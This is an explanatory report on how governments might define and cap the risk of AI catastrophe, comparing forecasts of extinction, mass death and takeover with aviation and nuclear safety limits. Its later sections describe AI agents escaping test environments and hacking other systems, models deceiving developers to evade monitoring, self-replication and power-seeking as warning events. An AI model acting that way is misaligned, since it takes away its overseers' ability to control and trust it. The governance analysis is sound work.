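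### A limit for people alive today

A workable definition of this category would be that *within any five years, AI contributes materially to the deaths of at least 10 million people, through one event or a connected series of events*. This includes the pandemic and the nuclear war, and the depression if enough people die. Ten million is still a somewhat arbitrary number, but disasters of that size are rare and terrible enough that governments of very different kinds could agree to limit them. One practical advantage of setting the threshold at a tenth of humanity is that forecasters have already estimated the probability of a catastrophe that large.

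This definition avoids a dispute that makes existential catastrophe difficult to negotiate. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that judging how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a lesser one means answering controversial questions, especially how much weight to give people who might live in the future. Critics of giving them great weight fear a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one", as the political scientist Joseph Nye put it in a passage quoted by Willis and colleagues. The parties can agree that 10 million deaths among people now alive would be a catastrophe without settling that dispute.

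A definition based on deaths would exclude a seizure of power without mass deaths, whether by machines or by a small group of people. It would also exclude the slow loss of human influence over economies and governments. A limit on deaths could even make these outcomes more likely. Suppose governments gave one agency control of all advanced AI, every biological laboratory and worldwide surveillance to enforce its orders. The risk of an engineered pandemic might fall sharply, and the world would be closer to staying within its limit, but whoever captured the agency could rule everyone else.

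## How the definition changes the probability estimates

Governments that set a ceiling on AI risk would need to know how likely each event that might count as a catastrophe is, and how much the definition changes the estimate. The best evidence comes from researchers who asked the same people about several events. If one group estimates the chance of extinction and another estimates the chance of a takeover, nobody can tell how much of the difference between their estimates comes from the events and how much from the people.

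### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about near-term politics and economics. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute paid prizes for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

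Participants forecast two levels of harm from AI. In a catastrophe, AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. In an extinction, AI kills everyone or reduces the population below 5,000, so a disaster with a few thousand survivors would count. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
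|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Population falls below 5,000 | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Population falls below 5,000 | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Suppose governments agree to a 1% ceiling on the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If a catastrophe means human extinction, the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38% is within the ceiling, and governments that trust the superforecasters don't have to reduce the risk. If it means the death of a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median is 2.13%, and those governments have to cut the risk by more than half. The AI experts' medians exceed the ceiling under both definitions, so governments that trust the experts would have to cut the risk by two-thirds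 under the first and by more than nine-tenths under the second. Lowering the threshold to 10 million deaths would require cuts at least as large as those for a tenth of humanity.

The choice of forecasters matters about as much as the choice of event. Superforecasters considered a catastrophe 5.6 times as likely as extinction by 2100, and AI experts considered it four times as likely. The experts' probability estimates were also 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Even a treaty that defined its event perfectly would have no usable estimate unless it also specified whose forecasts to use.

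The effect of the definition also depends on the period the estimate covers. The superforecasters thought a catastrophe was 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but only 5.6 times as likely by 2100. Several teams argued that it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone, including people in remote places. Perhaps they expected AI that could do this to arrive decades later than AI that could cause a lesser disaster.

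The definition also changes how AI ranks against other dangers. Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they put the chance of extinction through nuclear weapons at only 0.074%, about a fifth of their figure for AI. A government would therefore worry more about AI than about nuclear war if it cared only about extinction, and less if it cared about the death of a tenth of humanity.

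The institute couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so it rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-range forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. Among the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, the median forecast was 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction. A government relying only on them would conclude that extinction risk is below the 1% ceiling. This is weak evidence because the group had only five members. Skill at predicting other participants' forecasts may also have little to do with knowing what AI will do.

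Hadshar lists some older forecasts in which the definition mattered less. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the figures for 2100 were about 4% for an AI failure that kills a tenth of humanity and 1.9% for extinction. In a survey by Sandberg and Bostrom, the median was 5% both for superintelligent AI killing a billion people by 2100 and for extinction. Respondents may have assumed that a superintelligent system able to kill a billion people could kill the rest. If so, the death threshold matters most for accidents, misuse and systems of limited ability, and much less for a system that nobody could stop.

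### The million-year test

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes two groups of 11. The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The "concerned" participants were all experts, whom the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on existential risk. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

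They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The event had to meet one of three conditions:

- Humanity goes extinct.
- World output falls below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, and stays there for at least a million years.
- The population falls below one million and stays there for at least a million years.

To count, the two kinds of collapse had to begin before 2100. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.10% at the start of the project and the concerned group's was 25%. After two months of argument, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, so the gap had barely narrowed.

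This definition is much narrower than those of Bostrom, Ord and Greaves. The economy would have to shrink by about 99% and not recover for more than three times as long as our species has existed. A permanent dictatorship with eight billion subjects and working factories would not count, nor would rule by AI systems that kept people alive and comfortable. Drafters therefore cannot use the 20% as an estimate of permanent disempowerment. It is closer to an estimate of extinction, and it comes from people the organisers chose because they were worried about AI.

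The participants also answered a survey about a broader set of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The median estimate of the probability that at least one of these would happen in the next thousand years was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned.

These figures are far closer together than 0.12% and 20%, but both the harm and the period had changed, so the smaller gap cannot be attributed to the definition of harm alone. The survey also included a question about the broader harms before 2100, which makes it possible to separate the effects of the two changes.

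| Event and period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Any of the broader harms by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Any of the broader harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Widening the definition of harm multiplied the sceptics' estimate by about 63 and nearly doubled the concerned group's. The ratio of the concerned group's estimate to the sceptics' fell from 167 to less than five, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to 27. Only lengthening the period narrowed the gap, to 10 points, because the sceptics expected most of the harm after 2100 and the concerned group expected most of it before.

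No government would adopt a thousand-year budget, so the agreement over that period has little practical use. The middle row is more useful because, under a 1% ceiling for 2100, the two groups would disagree about whether the risk of existential catastrophe was acceptable, but both would consider the risk of the broader harms far too high. Each group had only 11 people, so the exact medians deserve little weight, but one or two unusual answers are unlikely to explain differences this large.

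The cause specified in the definition had an equally large effect. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 12% for extinction intended by an AI system, 3% for extinction an AI system caused unintentionally, and 0.5% for extinction people brought about using AI. By these estimates, the risk of extinction through misuse would already be below a 1% ceiling, while the risk of extinction intended by AI would be twelve times that ceiling. The sceptics put the probability for each of the three causes between 0.01% and 0.03%.

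The sceptics were more pessimistic than the concerned group about one outcome, a large fall in well-being by 2100 caused by human misuse of AI. They put the chance of this at 4%, while the concerned group put it at 2%. People who doubt that AI will cause extinction can still be very worried about its use for surveillance or propaganda.

### One researcher's estimates of three events

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, published separate estimates in 2023 because people kept confusing his answers to different questions. He gave a 22% chance of AI takeover. He also gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI able to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in the same period.

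The 20% for mass death consisted of 11 percentage points from takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. A limit on mass death would miss half of the takeover risk, because most people survive in half of the takeovers Christiano imagined. A limit on takeover would leave out the 9 points from other causes, which are nearly half of the risk of mass death. The 46% included all takeovers, mass death from other causes, and a further 15 points for failures such as a permanent dystopia created by people.

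Whether the 9 points count also depends on the causal test in the definition. Some of them come from a period of rapid change soon after powerful AI arrives, when another technology might cause the deaths. Christiano said he would not call such deaths "from AI". A treaty with a strict causal test might count as little as 11 of the 20 percentage points, while one with a loose test might count all 20.

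He also warned against reading much into the numbers, because he might answer the same question with 33%, 50% or 66% on different days as his rough impression varied. The difference between 20% and 22% is therefore meaningless, though 46% is far enough from 20% that the events probably do differ in likelihood.

When Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026, he wrote that the AI industry was not on track to reduce the risk of irreversible loss of control to "an acceptable level" (Gibbs 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*).

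In a November lecture quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He thought it "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Days later, he said in a podcast that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He was speaking as a private citizen.

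The definition of takeover had changed slightly. In 2023 it covered only rule by AI systems that neither shared human values nor cared much about helping people. In the lecture it meant that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and nobody could stop them, so rule by a kind AI system would count too. The broader definition probably explains little of the increase. Christiano attributed his alarm to developments over the previous three to six months, and the new figures also cover much shorter periods. The coin-flip estimate applies only if nobody slows development down.

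A 10% risk over a year is roughly 0.9% a month, so by Christiano's estimate the whole industry could be just within the 1% monthly limit that Lifland and colleagues proposed for each company. He said many people would probably die during or soon after a takeover, but he did not estimate how many. His new estimates can therefore be compared directly with a limit on disempowerment, but only loosely with a limit on deaths.

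### When the narrower event looks more likely

In the largest of these surveys, the median probability estimate was higher for a narrower event than for the broader event that includes it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal.

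AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains that each respondent saw one of three versions of a question, chosen at random. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differed as follows:

- How likely are future AI advances to cause this? The median was 5%.
- How likely is human inability to control advanced AI systems to cause this? The median was 10%.
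- How likely are future AI advances to cause this within the next 100 years? The median was 5%.

Extinction caused by a loss of control over AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. Its probability should therefore be no higher than that of extinction from AI advances overall, but the median estimate for it was twice as high.

Different people answered each version, so the result doesn't require any one respondent to have been inconsistent. Random assignment should still make the groups similar, and the 2022 survey found the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The wording probably contributed, because "inability to control" describes a way the disaster could happen, and people may find a disaster more plausible once they can picture it. Many people also answer in round numbers, so a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

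AI Impacts infers from these answers that the typical researcher sees a risk of at least 5%. By the same logic, the 10% answer to the narrower question implies that the broader risk is at least 10%. Researchers either underestimated the broader risk or overestimated the narrower one, and the survey doesn't show which. For a treaty, the same people should answer every version of the question and resolve any contradictions before anyone calculates a median. Otherwise a government could make the risk look smaller by commissioning an estimate of the broader event.

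The wording also combines two outcomes that a global limit could cover, extinction and disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for each, and suspects that the share for extinction is low. Headlines that report a 5% chance of extinction therefore overstate what the researchers said. If a treaty limited only the risk of extinction, this survey would provide only an upper bound on the median estimate.

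A more recent survey has the same problem. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for people who work on existential risk asked attendees how likely "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" was before 2100. The median of the 59 published answers was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Respondents' comments suggest they had different events in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another would not count a future as disempowerment as long as human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's humans were gone. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives today.

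The two surveys asked different people different questions, so they don't show that expert opinion rose from 5% to 25% between 2023 and 2026. AI Impacts approached researchers across the whole field, while the summit brought together people who had already chosen to work on these risks. The summit question also did not mention AI, so respondents could include nuclear war or a natural pandemic. In the 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 6%, twice the AI experts' figure for AI alone.

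### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

Many people object that nobody can know the probability of extinction, and that governments should not base a treaty on guesses. There is good evidence for the first claim. Well-informed people disagreed by a factor of 167 after weeks of discussion. The format of a question can matter even more than expertise. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, one group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Its estimates of the probability of extinction were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

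If the AI experts' 3% shrank by a factor of a million, it would be three in a hundred million, which is below almost any ceiling. An institute staff member, commenting on its announcement, expected a much smaller effect among experts, who had already formed views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. AI Impacts adds that researchers who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of other researchers, which would be surprising if careful thought made estimates fall sharply. But nobody in this exchange had tested the effect on experts, which would be easy and valuable to do.

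Past accuracy does not show whom to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-range questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relationship to their views on long-term risk.

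The superforecasters' mistake about progress still affects how to read their estimate of extinction. After the tournament, 78 of them estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The survey defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Their median rose from about 0.2% to 1%, the ceiling in the earlier example. Governments that now expect such AI well before 2070 should therefore not rely on the original 0.38%, and a treaty would need regularly updated estimates.

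In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest why so few people changed their minds. People making forecasts for a distant date run little risk of being embarrassed by a wrong answer and have less reason to look beyond evidence that supports what they already believe. If they are right, longer debates would not produce much agreement, but questions that can be answered sooner might.

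The second half of the objection is weaker. Governments that permit the development of powerful AI are guessing that the risk is acceptable, whether or not they write down a number. AI Impacts makes this point in defence of its survey. It also thinks researchers' guesses are better than the unstated guesses of government advisers, although it warns against treating the exact figures as reliable.

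People who disagree about a probability can still agree on whether it exceeds a limit. If the ceiling for this century were 0.1%, the tournament's superforecasters (0.38%) and AI experts (3%) would both consider the risk of extinction too high. In the follow-up, which used a slightly broader event, the sceptics (0.12%) and the concerned (20%) would also both consider the risk too high. Their estimates differ by a factor of 167, but they would disagree about whether the risk was too high only if the ceiling lay between those estimates. One sceptic argued that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity call for the same response, because both are far too high.

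The agreement is fragile at the lower end, since 0.12% is barely above 0.1% and the best-scoring superforecasters put extinction at only 0.088%. Estimates like these can show that a risk is probably tens of times too high, but a treaty that treated 0.9% as compliance and 1.1% as a violation would require more precision than any forecaster has.

### Which events have happened before

Estimates are easier to check for events that have happened often. The table shows how many past disasters, from any cause, meet each candidate definition.

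| Event | Past cases |
|---|---|
| Human extinction | None |
| Permanent disempowerment of humanity | None |
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | Possibly none |
| 10 million people die | More than ten |
| 1,000 people die from one plan, release or fault within a year | Many, including the Bhopal gas leak of 1984 |
| More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury in one incident | Very many |

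The third row is doubtful because the deadliest disasters were slow. Alexander (2023) notes in *The Extinction Tournament* that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over a few decades. A definition with a longer period would give forecasters these two cases to study.

Humans have never gone extinct, so people have to estimate the probability of extinction by comparison with something else. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and expected people to fare badly once AI became much more intelligent than them. Both comparisons are based on real evidence, but that evidence cannot show which one fits AI.

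Even the long lists in the lower rows consist almost entirely of disasters in which AI played no part. They help estimate baseline rates, such as how often industrial accidents or epidemics kill 1,000 people without AI, and they help explain how disasters spread and how societies recover. But they can't be used to estimate how much AI adds to the baseline. Investigators would have to examine new incidents one by one to find that out.

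Tracking new incidents would at least help settle disagreements about the smaller events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI contributes to 1,000 deaths at 5% a year, and another at 20%. The first estimate implies a 60% chance of ten years without such an event, and the second only 11%, so if ten years pass without one, the evidence strongly favours the first forecaster.

Ten years without an existential catastrophe would do almost nothing to settle the dispute over how likely one is, because both sides would expect that outcome. If the risk to 2100 were spread evenly over the years, the sceptics would give humanity a 99.98% chance of avoiding catastrophe in the first decade, and the concerned would give it about 97%.

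## Separate limits for each level of harm and for warning events

Governments could set a ceiling for each severity tier, meaning each level of harm with a stated lower bound, instead of choosing a single event. Under a single limit on incidents with more than 50 casualties, a country could make up for a growing risk of pandemics by preventing a few chemical leaks. Separate ceilings would rule this out. Other industries already set limits this way, and Koessler and colleagues note that risk thresholds with several pairs of likelihood and severity seem much more common than thresholds with only one.

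Governments could also limit precursor events, the observable failures that come before a catastrophe and make it more likely. Inspectors can count how often AI systems get out of their test environments, for example, whereas nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk against experience.

### Aviation's five classes of failure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft safety in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guide for manufacturers, sorts failures of an airliner's systems into five classes and pairs each class with a probability.

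| Class | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

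From the minor class upwards, each step in severity cuts the permitted probability by a factor of 100. The limit for a catastrophic failure, one in a billion, is less extreme than it sounds because it applies to a single flight hour. For an aircraft that stayed in the air all year, the limit would be about 1 in 114,000. If all the aircraft of one type fly 10 million hours between them, the chance at this limit that a given catastrophic failure ever happens to any of them is about 1%.

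British regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from a limit on all catastrophic system failures combined. When they certified Concorde, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore required all catastrophic system failures together to stay below one per 10 million flight-hours. Adding up every possible failure proved impractical, so they assumed there were no more than 100 and gave each an equal share of the limit, which was one per billion flight-hours.

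The drafters of an AI treaty could also start from a total and divide it, but they have no equivalent list of failures. Jackson and colleagues point out that traditional engineering methods assume analysts can identify most failures in advance, which is a poor assumption for general-purpose AI. If regulators divided a risk budget among 100 known routes to catastrophe, but there were 1,000 equally likely ones, the total risk could be ten times the agreed limit even if every known route stayed within its share.

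In addition to its probability limits, the FAA generally requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. A calculated probability of one in a billion is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The FAA found that evacuations vary too much to determine probabilities for emergency evacuation equipment, so it requires specific design features or reliability tests instead. An AI treaty could adapt the single-failure rule by requiring that no single software fault or employee can connect a sealed test system to the internet.

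Two features of the aviation scale would not suit a global limit on AI risk. First, a limit per flight-hour allows more accidents as traffic grows, so a similar limit per hour of AI use would permit ten times as many catastrophes if use grew tenfold. Second, the top class starts at two deaths, so it groups the loss of a small plane with the loss of a full airliner, while a scale for AI has to distinguish between much larger disasters.

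### Limits that depend on the number of deaths

An F–N curve is a graph of how often events kill N or more people. Regulators of chemical plants and dams compare the curve for a site with a limit line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives the general formula for such a line, which in simpler notation is

F(N) = C / Nᵃ

where F(N) is the highest permitted annual frequency of events with at least N deaths, C is the permitted frequency of events with at least one death, and a determines how steeply the line falls.

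If a = 1, an event with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. The textbook calls this risk neutral because it gives equal weight to frequency and deaths. If a = 2, the larger event must be a hundred times as rare, which the textbook calls risk averse. People who prefer a = 2 regard one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each.

The Netherlands uses a = 2 and C = 0.001 for hazardous industrial sites. An accident with at least ten deaths may happen at a site no more than once in 100,000 years, and one with at least 100 deaths no more than once in 10 million years. The authorities use the line as a reference and have to justify accepting any risk, whether it is above or below the line.

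Because the Dutch line applies to each site, the total risk depends on the number of sites. With 1,000 sites at the limit, the country could expect an accident with at least 100 deaths about once in 10,000 years. TU Delft describes a method for deriving the line for a single site from a national ceiling. A global AI budget would likewise need to set a line for the whole world first and then divide it into shares for companies or countries.

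### Extending the line to all of humanity

Suppose governments allow AI to cause an event with 100 or more deaths once a century, so that F(100) = 0.01. Then C is 0.01 × 100 = 1 if a = 1, and 0.01 × 100² = 100 if a = 2. With C and a set, the formula gives the limit for every other number of deaths.

| Deaths | Permitted per year, a = 1 | Permitted per year, a = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
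| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 million or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a trillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

With a = 1, the limit would allow AI to cause human extinction at most once in 8 billion years. With a = 2, the interval would be more than 40 million times the age of the universe.

Nobody could demonstrate that AI met either limit. It takes about 3/p years without an event to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that its annual probability is below p. For the looser of the two limits, that is 24 billion years.

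Calculation cannot replace experience here, because the calculation may be wrong. Suppose engineers conclude that extinction is impossible, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that they have overlooked something and that the true risk is one in a thousand a year. No safety argument about AI deserves nearly that much confidence, yet even then the overall risk would be one in a billion a year, eight times the looser limit.

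Existing forecasts are also far above the line. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100 comes to roughly 1 in 20,000 a year, about 400,000 times the looser limit. Governments that applied the line literally would have to stop developing advanced AI. Some people would welcome that, but governments should make that decision openly rather than arrive at it by extending a rule about accidents that kill 100 people.

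F–N lines also have a flaw unrelated to extinction. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. For example, under the line with a = 1 above, a technology that kills exactly 100 people every 90 years, and causes no other deaths, breaks the limit, though it kills only about 1.1 people a year on average. A technology that lies exactly on the line at every point up to 8 billion deaths meets the limit, though it kills about 23 people a year on average.

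Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm from accidents, measured by how bad each outcome is. That avoids the inconsistency, but governments would have to agree on how bad each outcome is, and the average for AI would depend heavily on the probability of extinction, the figure they know least about.

### A separate ceiling for the worst outcomes

A better solution is to end the line before it reaches kinds of disaster that nobody has experienced. TU Delft notes that regulators can cut off a limit line at a chosen probability or number of deaths. Drafters could then set the ceilings for the worst tiers directly. The figures below are only illustrative.

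| Tier | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| AI contributes to at least 1,000 deaths through one plan, release or fault | One event per decade on average |
| AI contributes to at least 10 million deaths within five years | 1% per century |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.1% per century |
| AI causes permanent disempowerment | 0.1% per century |

The first three ceilings become stricter as the number of deaths rises. Extinction already counts toward the ceiling on the wider event, so a looser ceiling on extinction alone would add little. Disempowerment needs its own row because it can happen without killing anyone, and an F–N curve covers only events that cause deaths.

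In this illustration, the ceilings fall more slowly than a risk-neutral line (a = 1). A risk-neutral line that allowed 1,000 deaths once a decade would allow extinction with a probability of only about one in 80 million a year, which is 800 times stricter than the table. A critic could fairly say that the table is most lenient about the worst outcome. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on an OECD website, makes a similar general argument that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, whether or not developers can comply.

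That is a good reason not to treat 0.1% a century as safe. But a limit offers little protection if nobody can tell whether the world is meeting it. British nuclear regulators use two thresholds for a similar problem. According to Koessler and colleagues, the regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable only below 1 in a million. A treaty could likewise set two numbers for the extinction tier: a firm limit that forecasters can say something useful about, and a much lower goal. Developers who met the limit would still have to keep reducing the risk.

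### How nuclear regulators use warning events

Long before anyone proposed this for AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to limit harms that are too rare to observe. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes the two numerical health goals it adopted in 1986. For an average person living within a mile of a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

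To estimate these risks, analysts must work out how radiation would spread and whom it would reach. Regulators commonly use two other quantities instead, which are how often the reactor core is damaged and how often a large amount of radioactive material escapes early in an accident. EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, describes these as simpler and less costly to estimate. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is less than once in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. In 1986 it also proposed a guideline of less than once in a million years for a large release.

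Core damage is a precursor to a release. If most catastrophes come through a particular precursor, then

P(catastrophe) ≈ precursor frequency × P(catastrophe | precursor)

where the last term is the probability that a precursor, once it has happened, leads to catastrophe. An expert committee that advises the NRC recommended that fewer than one in ten core melts should lead to a large release. If a reactor just meets both objectives, the frequency of a large release is

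1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year.

The committee divided the problem this way because it doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that core melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 years, given the possibility of earthquakes, sabotage and combinations of failures. Two moderate claims, one about the core and one about the containment building around it, were easier to defend than one extreme claim. Separate limits also prevent an operator from combining excellent core protection with a weak containment building.

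The formula is accurate only when its result is small. If there are an average of five precursors a year and each has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, it gives an annual probability of 150%. If the precursors happen independently and at random, the correct figure is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. Analysts also have to add the probability of catastrophes that happen without the precursor, and do a separate calculation for each kind of precursor.

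A substitute can also turn out much stricter than the goal behind it. NRC staff spent several years trying to define a "large release". In 1993 they concluded that a limit of one in a million would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals however they defined the term, and the commission let them stop. Drafters of an AI limit could make the same mistake if they chose a strict limit on a precursor before working out what it implied.

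A limit on a warning event can cover harms that the drafters left out of their main goals. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's health goals do not cover contaminated land, although its staff acknowledged after Chernobyl that contamination can be a major harm to society. Preventing core damage reduces the risk of contamination anyway. Similarly, a limit on AI systems escaping their developers' control would reduce the risks of extinction, disempowerment and mass casualties, even if governments never agreed on which of these was the catastrophe.

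### Weighing near misses

Core damage is too rare to show whether reactors are becoming safer, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also studies smaller failures. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* page describes how staff rank incidents at American plants by the probability that they would have led to core damage. An incident counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. The agency has judged its own performance against a target of zero significant precursors a year.

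In one decade, the NRC documented 149 precursors. The last significant one it had identified by then dated from 2002, when staff found several faults at the same time at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The danger depends on how likely each precursor was to lead to core damage, as well as on the total. The expected number of core-damage accidents over the decade would be 0.00015 if each precursor had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one, and 0.15 if each had a one-in-a-thousand chance. An AI treaty would similarly need to weigh each incident by how close it came to disaster.

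### Which warning events could an AI treaty limit?

American state laws already provide one candidate. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. California lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
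- A catastrophic risk, as the act defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last item is clearly a near miss. The second can be the catastrophe itself, and the first and third require that somebody has already died or been hurt. If a hostile government stole the world's most capable model but had not yet used it, the theft would not count, though it could be one of the most important warnings a regulator ever received. For a precursor limit, drafters should remove the injury requirement from the first and third items and leave out the second.

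A second candidate is an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment. Reuters reported in December 2026 that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that year that AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Such a case might not be a critical safety incident in California if nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive its developer. But it is a good precursor for a treaty to count, because an AI system that seized power would probably have to get past its developer's controls first, and investigators can often establish from computer records whether a system has done so.

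The definition would still need to distinguish more serious cases from less serious ones. An agent that follows a link to a public website because an engineer left a connection open is less worrying than one that finds an unknown flaw in the software and uses it to break out. A treaty could count only cases in which a system gains access that its developer meant to deny it, and grade them by what the system does next.

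A third candidate is a red line, an absolute ban on a particular use or behaviour of AI. If the banned act could lead to catastrophe, the ban amounts to a precursor limit of zero. Jackson and colleagues trace the idea partly to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which ban the weapons outright instead of trying to manage the danger. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and more than 50 organisations called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. The Paris declaration of November 2026 contains no shared risk limits and did not achieve this.

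The article on the OECD website distinguishes banned uses, such as mass surveillance, from banned behaviours, which a system must avoid even when told to do them, such as helping a user make a biological weapon. Some of its examples are clearly precursors to catastrophe. A system that copies itself without permission has taken a step towards escaping human control, and help with a biological weapon is a step towards a pandemic. Other examples, such as impersonating a human, may deserve a ban but have a much weaker connection to mass death or permanent disempowerment. Being on a list of red lines is not enough reason to include them in a risk budget.

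Some limits are also much easier to define than others. According to the article, self-replication is fairly easy to define because it involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is harder, since a system might acquire more computing power simply to finish a task its user gave it. The article suggests banning actions that give a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That wording is too broad, because an agent could break the rule by installing useful software with its user's permission. Adding "without authorisation" would exclude many harmless cases.

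The article accepts that developers probably cannot prove that current language models will stay within such limits. The models' internal workings are opaque, and people search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, so a low failure rate in ordinary tests is weak evidence that a model will stay within the limits. The article concludes that developers should have to find safer designs. A less demanding treaty could treat a red line as the NRC treats its target of zero significant precursors: one violation would trigger an investigation and corrective measures, but developers would not have to prove beforehand that a violation was impossible.

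### Can warning events measure the risk of catastrophe?

Little is known about how likely an AI warning event is to lead to catastrophe. Suppose governments want the risk of catastrophe from escaped agents to stay below 1 in 100,000 a year. They can allow one escape per decade if one escape in 10,000 would end in catastrophe, or 100 a year if one in 10 million would. No evidence settles which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer will change as systems become more capable, because their escapes will be more dangerous.

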